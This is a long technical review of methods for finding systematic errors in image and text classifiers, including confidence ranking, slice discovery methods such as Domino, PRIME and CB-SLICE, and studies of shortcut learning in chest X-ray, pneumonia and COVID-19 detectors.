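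The researchers hid each word in the training texts that contained it and measured the average change in the classifier's output. They took the 2,000 words with the largest positive or negative effects and asked five people per word whether the direction of the effect made sense. They had the answers within an hour. At least three people agreed on 1,725 words, and they judged the classifier wrong about 161 of them. For instance, it treated "Netflix" as negative and "Panera", a restaurant chain, as positive.

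A misjudged word does not make every prediction wrong, so Liu and colleagues used LIME to measure how much it matters in each new text. Their score is

$$e = \frac{\text{sum of the contributions of misjudged words}}{\text{sum of all contributions in favour of the prediction}}$$

The classifier labelled "Panera gives me diarrhea" as positive. "Panera" contributed 0.576 to this prediction and "gives" 0.046, so e is 0.576 / (0.576 + 0.046) = 0.93. In "Panera is good", "Panera" contributed 0.153 and "good" 0.152, so e is 0.50 and an alarm is less likely. Unlike low confidence, the score also gives the user a reason for the alarm.

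The next table shows how many of the flagged predictions were really wrong when each method flagged the same number.

| Predictions flagged | Lowest confidence | Misjudged words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71.0% | 82.0% |
| 200 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| 300 | 68.6% | 75.0% |
| 400 | 69.2% | 69.8% |

The word-based alarm was clearly better for the first few hundred predictions, but the advantage was gone by 400. Since the classifier was wrong on 54% of the test set, even random flags would have been right about half the time. The alarm cannot flag a text that contains none of the 161 words, and Liu and colleagues did not report what share of all errors it caught.

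Its main strength may be that it catches some errors that a cut-off on confidence would rarely catch. At a strict setting, about 40% of the errors it flagged had a confidence above 0.7.

### Confidence under changed conditions

Confident errors become more common when inputs differ from the training data. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on tissue scans from a hospital that had not supplied training data. They found that the gap to the perfect order widened as the differences grew, and they describe the classifiers as "over-confidently wrong".

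Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a more serious failure with satellite and aerial images. They tested 16 encoders (networks that turn images into embeddings), each with a simple classifier on top, on clean images and on images with artificial cloud, blur or noise. On clean images, rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest. As the corruption increased, this benefit fell to zero. For the most overconfident encoders it became negative, so the rejected predictions were right more often than the rest.

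The gap to the perfect order, averaged over all possible shares of answered inputs, rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under moderate cloud and 0.201 under the heaviest cloud. In the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was 15%, yet the classifiers were still so confident that they would have declined almost no inputs. The low accuracy is understandable, since such cloud may hide much of the ground, but a useful confidence score would have fallen too. Rescaling the logits on clean data did not help.

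Other signals can improve the ranking, but none is clearly best. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites a benchmark of medical images under changed conditions in which no confidence score was best throughout. Gogulapati tried adding the distance between an image's embedding and the average embedding of its predicted class, which made the ranking worse.

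Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, argue that distances of this kind mostly measure how clearly an image belongs to its class, which the confidence already reflects. Their method, CANARY, first removes the directions in which the embeddings vary most. It then measures how far the image is, in the remaining directions, from correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and combines this distance with the confidence. CANARY ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of the 385 combinations they tested of a classifier and a changed condition.

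The improvement was largest on natural changes, such as drawings of objects or photographs from unusual angles, and small where confidence already ranked errors well. For two versions of the same network, the ranking score rose by 0.42 percentage points for the version with the poorer confidence and by 0.08 for the other. Like confidence, CANARY produces one number per image, so an engineer fixing the errors still has to work out what the flagged images have in common.

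## Domino and the search for groups of errors nobody has labelled

Barlow describes groups of errors using neurons that people then have to interpret. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presented the first slice discovery method that describes each group in words, so its output is a list of failure hypotheses. A year later, researchers studied how often such hypotheses are right.

### Grouping images by appearance and by error

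Domino uses the images, their true labels and the classifier's predictions, and needs no access to the classifier's internals. It works in three steps:

1. CLIP, or a similar network, turns every image and every phrase on a long list into embeddings in one space.
2. A mixture model divides the images into groups that look alike and on which the classifier behaves alike.
3. Domino gives each group the phrase that lies closest to it.

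The mixture model treats each image as a draw from one of several groups. Group j has a size, a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings, and its own frequencies of true labels and predictions. Domino adjusts all of these to maximise the log-likelihood

$$\ell = \sum_{i} \log \sum_{j} P(S_j)\; P(z_i \mid S_j)\; P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here z is the embedding of image i, y is its true label, ŷ is the classifier's prediction, and P(S) is the share of images in the group. The weight γ sets how strongly the grouping favours errors over coherence. When γ is large, the groups contain many errors but may have no visible theme, and when it is small, they are easy to describe but the classifier may handle them well.

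Suppose the classifier has missed a car, and the mixture model must assign the photograph to one of two equally large groups of cars. The classifier misses 80% of the cars in group A and 5% of those in group B, but the photograph's embedding fits group B twice as well. With γ = 0, the model uses only the embedding, and the probability of group A is one third. With γ = 1, it is 0.8 / (0.8 + 2 × 0.05), or 89%. With γ = 10, the value used in the experiments, the miss multiplies the odds of group A by 16¹⁰, about a trillion.

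Such a large weight makes sense because the embeddings have up to 128 dimensions, and small differences in each can multiply into very large differences in fit. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding the classifier's loss to the embedding as one more number often failed, probably because the other numbers outweighed it. They fitted 25 groups and kept those in which the predictions differed most from the true labels.

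To name a group, Domino takes the average embedding of its images and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase t with the largest value of

$$t \cdot (\bar z_{\text{slice}} - \bar z_{\text{class}})$$

Without the subtraction, the best phrase for almost any group of car photographs would probably be "car". Domino can only choose descriptions from its list, which for ImageNet consisted of "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words in the English Wikipedia.

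### Car interiors and police vehicles

In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues tried Domino on ResNet-18, a common image classifier, which they used to tell cars from other things. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.998, but it still made 155 errors with a cut-off of 0.5. Some of these were probably labelling mistakes, since several photographs of cars were labelled "not a car".

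Domino sorted the errors into groups of photographs showing car interiors, cars driving off-road, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles. It also returned a group whose images seemed to have nothing in common. Stanford AI Lab points out that a company building self-driving cars may not care about interiors, while a Formula 1 broadcaster would care a lot about racing cars.

The researchers confirmed these descriptions by looking through the images in each group. This check shows that the interiors group consists of interiors, but not how well the classifier performs on photographs of interiors in general.

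### 1,235 classifiers with known weak spots

To estimate how often Domino works, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 1,235 classifiers (984 on photographs, 221 on chest X-rays and 30 on recordings of brain activity) to do badly on slices they had chosen. In one example, they trained a classifier to detect neckties in photographs of celebrities, selected so that glasses and neckties usually appeared together. It correctly classified 99.1% of the people without a tie, but only 51.9% of the people without a tie who wore glasses. Domino found this slice, and the ten images it ranked highest all showed people with glasses and no tie.

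Precision-at-10 is the share of these top ten images that belong to the planted slice, and most later studies also use it. The researchers planted three kinds of slices. For photographs, they also checked whether Domino's phrases included the slice's name or a synonym.

| Kind of slice | How the researchers made it | Name ranked first | Name in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | The slice makes up 1–10% of its class | 34.7% | 57.4% |
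| Correlation | The label goes together with another property | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy labels | Up to 30% of the slice's labels are wrong | 39.0% | 48.7% |

Domino found 36% of the 1,235 slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The researchers also report that it gave the exact name of the slice in 35% of settings. Judging by the table, the 35% is for rare slices, and the average for photographs is a little higher. The naming results do not cover X-rays or brain recordings.

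They then varied one step at a time. Some of these tests used simulated predictions, with errors scattered at random outside the planted slice, so that Domino could not lower its score by finding some other real weakness. In these tests, embeddings learned from images or recordings paired with text raised precision over the best alternative by 9 points for photographs, 7 for X-rays and 17 for brain recordings.

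With trained classifiers on photographs, however, CLIP did no better than BiT, a network trained on images alone. Both beat the classifier's own last layer, which earlier methods had used, by nearly 15 points. The text apparently did not help to find the groups in that setting, though it was useful for naming them. The classifier's own layer did much better on correlation slices than on the others, presumably because a classifier has to represent glasses in order to rely on them.

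The grouping algorithm mattered more. On rare and noisily labelled slices of photographs, the mixture model reached a precision of 0.639, about twice that of the next best method with the same embeddings. On correlation slices, it did worse than a baseline that only sorts the images by true label and prediction. This may be because sorting alone can come close to isolating the slice. For example, most of the necktie classifier's false positives are people wearing glasses.

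### What fifteen readers made of the slices

An engineer who uses slice discovery on an ordinary classifier doesn't know the right answer and has to interpret the groups. The students in the study by Johnson and colleagues were in this position, because nobody had planted a defect in the model, a ResNet-18 that lists the objects in everyday photographs. About half of their hypotheses about the model's failures held up.

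The researchers chose five objects: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot, and four random samples of photographs in which the model had missed the object, 60 slices in all. Like Domino, PlaneSpot clusters images by embedding and error, but it uses a different embedding and clustering algorithm.

Each of the 15 participants saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source each came from. Three people described each slice. For each slice, they first looked at 40 random photographs of the object, with the model's errors marked. Then they saw the slice's top 20 photographs, wrote down one group on which they thought the model did worse, and marked the photographs that fitted their description. They did not see Domino's phrases, so the study tests only its groups.

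To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank the test photographs of that object by how well they fitted the description, then picked out by hand up to 40 that did fit. They compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the object. If they found fewer than 15 fitting photographs, they left the hypothesis unchecked. The photographs were a new sample, but they came from the same test set as the slices, so they were not independently collected data.

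| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Of the advantages Domino and PlaneSpot had over random errors, only Domino's was statistically significant. Readers who saw only randomly chosen errors were still right about a third of the time.

Participants found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than the random errors, and their descriptions of the slices fitted more of the photographs. But hypotheses that fitted more photographs were no more reliable. Among the hypotheses from these two methods, the correlation between the number of fitting photographs and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08, and the success rate was 60% for the best-fitting hypotheses and 61% overall.

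Readers also described the same slice differently. All three agreed on only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one that each described as some version of "broccoli on pizza". For 30% of the slices, they gave three different descriptions. More than one description of a slice can be correct, but a team that relies on a single reader may well act on a different hypothesis than a team with a different reader would.

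### Why a coherent slice can mislead

Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods themselves cause the wrong hypotheses. A slice discovery method looks for errors, so it tends to display the errors within a group and leave out the successes. Suppose the model errs on a share e of the images in some group, and the method is w times as likely to display an error as a success. Then

$$\text{share of errors on display} = \frac{w\,e}{w\,e + (1 - e)}$$

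Suppose the model misses 30% of all giraffes and the same share of giraffes standing among trees. With w = 7, errors make up 2.1 / (2.1 + 0.7), or 75%, of the photographs displayed. The reader sees 20 giraffes among trees, 15 of them missed, and concludes that trees are the problem. The description fits every photograph, but the model is just as accurate on giraffes among trees as on giraffes overall.

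The reader can't notice this from the slice, because a group with e = 0.75 and no selection would look the same. Making the slice more coherent doesn't help. The remedy is to look at other images that fit the description, which several participants asked to do. Johnson and colleagues recommend tools that let users test a hypothesis immediately, and suggest that these tools search first for images that contradict it.

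### Tags first, errors second

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, reversed Domino's order of work. A tagging network first lists what is in every image, with words such as "grass" or "hang". For each class, PRIME then tries all combinations of up to four tags and keeps those that meet three conditions:

- Enough images have all the tags, for instance 30.
- The classifier's accuracy on these images is far below its accuracy on the class, for instance by 30 percentage points.
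- Every tag is necessary, so that dropping any one of them gives a clearly easier group.

A classifier of 17 kinds of animals was 86.2% accurate on apes overall, but 41.9% accurate on ape images tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". Rezaei and colleagues repeated the measurement on images not used in the search. Accuracy was 41.2% with all three tags, about 55% with any two, and about 70% with any one.

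PRIME avoids the selection effect because it counts every image with the tags, including those the classifier got right. However, a class has about 100 tags, which allow about four million combinations of up to four. Most occur in too few images to qualify, but a few of the rest will have low accuracy by chance. The failure modes therefore had to be tested on unseen images, and accuracy was low there too. For animal groups defined by three tags, it was on average 26.8 points lower than for the class, compared with 8.2 points lower for images with at least one of the tags. PRIME also generated new pictures from some descriptions, and in the examples it shows, the classifier did worse on these than on pictures generated from easy descriptions.

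Rezaei and colleagues also argue that clustering embeddings is a poor way to find groups that can be described. In a set of face photographs labelled for 40 attributes, two faces that shared at least five attributes had CLIP embeddings further apart than those of two random faces 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if shared attributes made no difference. A cluster will therefore usually mix faces that have a given attribute with faces that lack it.

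PRIME can only be as good as its tagging network, which would probably do badly on medical scans. The tags can also be ambiguous. "White" may refer to the fox or to something behind it, and PRIME does not distinguish the two.

### Whole sentences as hypotheses

A list of tags cannot describe some conditions. For example, from the tags "bicycle", "person" and "hidden", we cannot tell whether the bicycle or the person is hidden. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from sentences such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". The method, developed at Apple, is mainly for object detectors.

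A language model generates conditions that might make the task difficult, partly from general knowledge and partly from captions of the images. A vision-language model then classifies whether each condition holds for each object. The softmax of its logits for "yes" and "no" gives a score between 0 and 1.

GH-ESD accepts a condition if errors become more frequent as this score rises. It rejected "very distant cars", for example, because the errors followed no consistent trend. The objects include correct detections, so the selection effect does not arise here either.

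For the evaluation, three researchers defined 21 failure conditions of real detectors, and annotators labelled the matching objects. GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73, and the best competitor, which combines tags, reached 0.63. GH-ESD also returned far fewer slices, which may matter more to a user. It returned 102, and a language model judged 74% of them relevant to a known failure. The competitor returned 3,666, of which 36% were judged relevant.

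The benchmark is easier than real use because the researchers replaced the detectors' predictions with correct ones wherever an object fell outside the listed conditions, so almost every remaining error belonged to a group the methods were meant to find. The trend test raised the combined measure of precision and recall by only 3.7% over a simple threshold on the error rate. It also ran on the same images being examined, so it does not check the results on new data.

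In one experiment, the researchers searched a separate training set for bicycles partly hidden by people and gave those images extra weight while retraining a detector. Its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on all the bicycle images. This supports the hypothesis, but the score covers all bicycles, so it does not show that the hidden ones improved most.

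### Errors in the concepts behind a decision

Domino, PRIME and GH-ESD all use another network to describe images, so a description may be unrelated to how the classifier works. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts human-named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the class from these concepts alone. If the class is wrong, the model either predicted a concept wrongly or predicted the wrong class from correct concepts.

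CB-SLICE first looks for the concepts that influence the wrong predictions. For an image and a concept i that the model considers present with probability c, it computes

$$T_i = (1 - c_i)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat y_{c_i = 0} \,\|\, \hat y) + c_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat y_{c_i = 1} \,\|\, \hat y)$$

The two terms measure how far the class probabilities ŷ would move if someone set the concept to "absent" or "present". CB-SLICE then clusters the misclassified images by their logits for the most influential concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine which images belong to it. The formula may give a low score to a concept that the model gets wrong with high confidence. If the model is almost certain that a concept is present, the first term gets almost no weight and the second is close to zero.

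On four datasets with known slices, CB-SLICE's precision-at-10 ranged from 0.78 to 1.00, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino on the same models. CB-SLICE's explanations can also be more specific than the known slice. In one group, the model misclassified landbirds as waterbirds because it wrongly predicted that they were medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. The model correctly classified roughly 80% of the landbirds photographed on water, so the background alone does not explain these errors. In another group, the model predicted all the listed concepts correctly, but the combination was rare in its training data, as with men who have blond hair.

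CB-SLICE builds its groups from errors only, which exposes it to the selection effect. Konforti and colleagues judged the newly found groups by inspection and did not check them on new images. The method also requires a concept bottleneck model and reliable concept labels. An engineer with an ordinary classifier would have to train a second model, which might not fail in the same way.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. On a standard set of landbird and waterbird images, Domino's precision-at-10 is 1.00 in the Apple study but 0.53 for an ordinary network in the study by Konforti and colleagues. Part of the gap may be because Konforti and colleagues used validation images in which unusual combinations of bird and background are as rare as in the training data.

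### Asking an annotator the most useful questions

When a person can recognise a slice but has no time to label thousands of examples, the system can choose which examples to ask about. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to online comments from a dataset for training toxicity classifiers. The annotator says whether a comment belongs to the slice, a small model learns from the answers, and the system next asks about the comments on which this model is least certain. The small model takes as input the internal activity of a language model, Llama 3.1, as Llama processes the comment.

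With 250 of the 12,504 available labels, the small model was 85.8% accurate at recognising comments that readers had marked "disagree". Slices defined by identity, such as comments about Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, probably because they share obvious words. With a simpler model, performance on the "disagree" and "sad" slices barely improved before 1,000 labels.

The accuracy figure is hard to judge without knowing the slice's size, since always answering "no" is accurate when few comments belong to the slice. The experiment also used slices that people had already defined, and did not measure whether a toxicity classifier does worse on them. The output is a rule for membership, not a description in words, so it provides no failure hypothesis to check, and someone would still have to work out what the comments share.

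### Agents that test their own explanations

A language model can also take over the checking. MAIA, an agent that researchers at MIT introduced in 2024, runs experiments on vision models. It can find the images that score highest for a class, generate new images, edit existing ones and record how the score changes. To test whether a suit detector responds to colour, for example, it can recolour a suit and run the detector again. It keeps experimenting until it reaches a conclusion.

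MAIA does not test its own conclusions. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) added that step in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. When their agent, SAIA, concludes that a model relies on some attribute, a separate copy of its language model writes prompts for two sets of pictures, one with the attribute and one without, and an image generator produces them. If the model's scores for the two sets differ too little, SAIA examines the exceptions and starts again. In one case, SAIA had concluded that a model recognises teddy bears more readily in educational settings. It then found that the highest scores went to pictures of children playing with the bear, and revised its explanation. SAIA usually stopped after two to four rounds.

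Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with planted dependencies, which lower an object's score when a chosen property, such as a beach in the background, is missing. SAIA's explanations predicted the scores of new generated images better than explanations from a MAIA-style agent with the same tools, and they improved with each round. SAIA's advantage was modest when a language model compared explanations with the true dependency. The language model preferred SAIA's about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

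Some models depend on two properties at once, such as a bench detector that relies on the bench being both wooden and on a beach. SAIA identified both properties in four of these models and the MAIA-style agent in none, but only five such models were tested. When either property was enough, SAIA found both in one model out of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

SAIA also examined two widely used vision models. It reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom behind them, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Unlike Domino, SAIA tests every explanation on new pictures, but these are synthetic. An image generator prompted to leave out the crosswalk may also change the street, the light or the pedestrian's pose, and it may draw rare scenes badly.

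The experiments measure scores, and a lower score does not necessarily mean an error. YOLOv8 may still detect most pedestrians who are nowhere near a crosswalk. To measure how often it misses them, an engineer needs real, labelled photographs of such pedestrians.

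## Chest X-ray classifiers that rely on the treatment or the hospital

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Many images labelled "pneumothorax" in a hospital's archive therefore show patients who already have a drain. A classifier trained on these images can score well by detecting the tube, and may then miss patients who have not yet been treated.

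### Patients with and without a drain

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found this failure in a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as "drain" or "no drain" so the researchers could score the network on each group separately.

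| Pneumothorax cases | AUROC | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 0.87 | |

AUROC is the probability that a random X-ray with the disease gets a higher score than a random X-ray without it. The network did worst on patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who most needed a diagnosis because the condition can be fatal without treatment but is usually benign once treated.

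The reported figures are not quite consistent. If the researchers compared both groups with the same disease-free images, the overall AUROC must be the average of the two groups' AUROCs, weighted by group size. They report that 80% of the cases had a drain, which would give an overall AUROC of 0.91 rather than the reported 0.87. The counts in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) give a share of 63% in the collection's official test set, which would give 0.88.

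Treated cases might be easier to detect for a reason other than the drain, such as the size of the pneumothorax, so the gap between the groups does not prove that the network uses the drain. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* makes this alternative explanation unlikely. It tested CheXNet, the design that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had examined, on other X-rays sorted by pneumothorax size. CheXNet did poorly at every size when no drain was visible, and its performance rose with the share of patients who had one. Erasing the drain from an X-ray and checking whether the score falls would be a more direct test.

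### Three ways to find a hidden group

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for the general problem, in which a class contains unrecognised subgroups and the classifier does worse on some of them. They compare three ways of finding these subgroups.

- In schema completion, an expert lists the subgroups in advance and labels them in the test data, as the radiologist did for hip fractures. The list can omit an important group, and a new treatment can make it obsolete.
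- In error auditing, a person looks through the errors for a pattern. This is how the radiologist discovered the drains. It can reveal a group that nobody expected, but the person may overlook a rare one.
- In algorithmic measurement, software splits a class into clusters, and a person examines those with many errors.

For the third approach, the researchers clustered the test images of each class by the network's internal activity just before the final scores. They tried two to five clusters and chose a pair with very different error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so someone comparing the two would have a good chance of noticing the difference. The same procedure failed on X-rays of arms and legs. The network detected abnormal images with metal implants much better than those with degenerative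 joint disease (AUROC 0.98 and 0.76), but the two clusters contained similar shares of implants (29% and 26%).

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* that a network's internal activity may hide the differences that cause errors, because training teaches the network to ignore differences in how images were taken. So instead of clustering images by that activity, they measured how much coarse and fine detail each X-ray contains and grouped images with similar profiles. AUROC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and label mix, in some cases nearly twice as much. However, the researchers could not readily attribute the differences to anything visible or to the patients' demographics. A hospital could use such a group as a warning, but radiologists would have no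 proposed explanation for the errors to assess.

### Pneumonia at other hospitals

Drains are common in most hospitals, but some cues are specific to one hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They used X-rays from Indiana only for testing.

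| Training images | AUROC, new images from the same source | AUROC, the other training hospital | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | | 0.815 |

The pooled network scored 0.931 on images from both hospitals together, but when the researchers tested it on each hospital separately, it scored 0.733 on NIH images and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images. These separate scores were about the same as those of the networks trained on one hospital, so the improvement came from comparisons between images from different hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had the label "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so a network can do well on the combined images by giving every Mount Sinai patient a higher pneumonia score.

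We can calculate how far this rule would get without any medical information. About 91.5% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 79.9% of the others came from the NIH. If a tie within one hospital counts as half a success, then

$$\text{AUROC} \approx 0.915 \times 0.799 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.915 \times 0.201 + 0.085 \times 0.799) \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

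The rule requires recognising the hospital, and a separate network did this correctly for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not solve the problem, because the network could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

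Zech and colleagues tested whether a network uses the hospital to predict pneumonia, since another network's ability to recognise the hospital does not show this. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients had pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC, new images from both | AUROC, Indiana |
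|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Networks did better on the hospitals they were trained on when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, but they did worse in Indiana than the network trained on balanced data. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the networks' performance changed with it. The Indiana scores are imprecise, since that collection had only 39 pneumonia cases. The network trained on all the data from both hospitals also did better in Indiana than either single-hospital network, so pooling the data may have helped, though by much less than the score of 0.931 suggests.

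A network trained and used at a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished emergency department images from inpatient ward images without error on the test set, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

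### COVID-19 and the markings on the film

In 2020, several research groups trained COVID-19 detectors by combining one collection in which every patient had the disease with another in which nobody did. Any systematic difference between the collections then predicts the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt detectors of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). One of their two datasets combined 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, with ChestX-ray14. The other took both its COVID-19 and its COVID-negative images from one region of Spain, which they expected to make it less prone to this problem.

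The networks had AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from their own sources, but 0.76 and 0.70 respectively when each was tested on the other's dataset. A drop like this shows that much of what a network learned does not transfer, but it does not identify the cause. The researchers ruled out two possible causes, the networks' complexity and the inclusion of COVID-19 cases without visible signs of the disease. Performance also dropped for simpler networks, and when the COVID-19 test cases were limited to those in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

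To look for the cause, they first made saliency maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference images x′, here X-rays without COVID-19. The relevance of pixel i in image x is

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

where α is a random number between 0 and 1 that picks a point on the path from x′ to x. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows, the corners of the image or the patient's shoulders. This evidence is weak by itself. Clark and colleagues found that such maps highlight a conspicuous mark whether or not the network learned anything from it, and relevance on the lungs does not show that the network recognises disease there.

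The second method was image-to-image translation with a CycleGAN, a pair of networks G and F. G learns to make an X-ray without COVID-19 look like one from the COVID-19 collection, and F does the reverse. Two further networks try to distinguish the results from real images. To keep G and F from inventing a different patient, training also penalises them if a round trip does not restore the original:

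$$L_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|F(G(X)) - X\|_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\|G(F(Y)) - Y\|_1$$

Here the CycleGAN translated X-rays without COVID-19 into X-rays with it, and the reverse. The translated images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also new or missing text markers and different brightness at the borders. Unlike a saliency map, a translated image shows how a region would have to change to look like the other class. But a CycleGAN is trained on the two collections of images without the classifier, so its changes show what a classifier could use. DeGrave and colleagues therefore ran the detectors on the translated images, and the predictions reliably switched. The detectors must rely on some of the changes, though this test does not show which.

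Finally, they edited single features by hand. The next table gives the detector's output for their published examples, with the log-odds converted to probabilities.

| Edit | Probability of COVID-19 before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a marker from a COVID-19 image on a negative image | about 1 in a million | 50% |
| Put a marker from a negative image on a COVID-19 image | 99.995% | 98.8% |
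| Move the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners | 0.001% | 0.8% |

As a control, the researchers swapped or pasted 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect than the real edit. The markers and the position of the shoulders therefore influence the output. But none of the real edits clearly reversed a diagnosis, so the detector must also have used other information. Edits can test only cues that someone has already thought of, so the researchers needed the maps and translations first.

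They warn that testing at other hospitals is not enough either. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and both also contained the difference in positioning. Shortcuts may therefore have raised even the scores of 0.70 and 0.76.

Other shortcuts have no location that a map could highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one property, and found that sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. In *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound*, an audit of eye images found that those of diabetic retinopathy came from a different source than those of the other six classes. The rule "1,024 pixels wide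 means diabetic retinopathy" was right for 11,221 of 11,223 images.

### Adding reports and metadata to slice discovery

Hospitals often keep a written report and technical metadata with each X-ray, which may name a cue that is hard to recognise in the image. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, use both to look for error attributes. A property is an error attribute if, within a class y, the error rate e is much higher for images that have the property than for those that lack it:

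$$e(S_{y,\,\text{attr}}) \gg e(S_{y,\,\neg\text{attr}})$$

Their framework needs only the classifier's predictions, not its internals or training data:

1. BioMedCLIP, a medical counterpart of CLIP, turns the image, the report and a text version of the metadata into embeddings.
2. The framework joins these end to end, compresses them, and applies Domino's mixture model to find slices with many errors.
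3. It scores each word t by how much more typical it is of the errors in a slice than of correctly classified images in the same class.
4. It checks whether the embeddings of the misclassified images are closer to the word than those of the correctly classified ones.

The score in the third step is the difference between two averages,

$$\text{DS}(t) = \mu_{\text{err}}(t) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(t)$$

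where μ is a word's average weight, which is high when the word is frequent in a text but rare in the collection. If "tube" averages 0.30 in the texts for the errors and 0.05 in the others, it scores 0.25.

Liu and colleagues planted three defects in classifiers trained on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of X-rays with reports. In the first, medical devices were correlated with the absence of pneumothorax, the reverse of the usual drain shortcut. In the second, the training data contained few side views of enlarged hearts. In the third, 30% of the abnormal frontal images had the wrong label. They repeated each test 100 times, with 1,000 training images and 300 test images. The first row of the table gives the share of all misclassified images that had the planted property, and the other rows give precision-at-10.

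| Input | Devices | Side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slice discovery | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |
| Images | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Images and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Images, reports and metadata | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| Reports and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Metadata | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |

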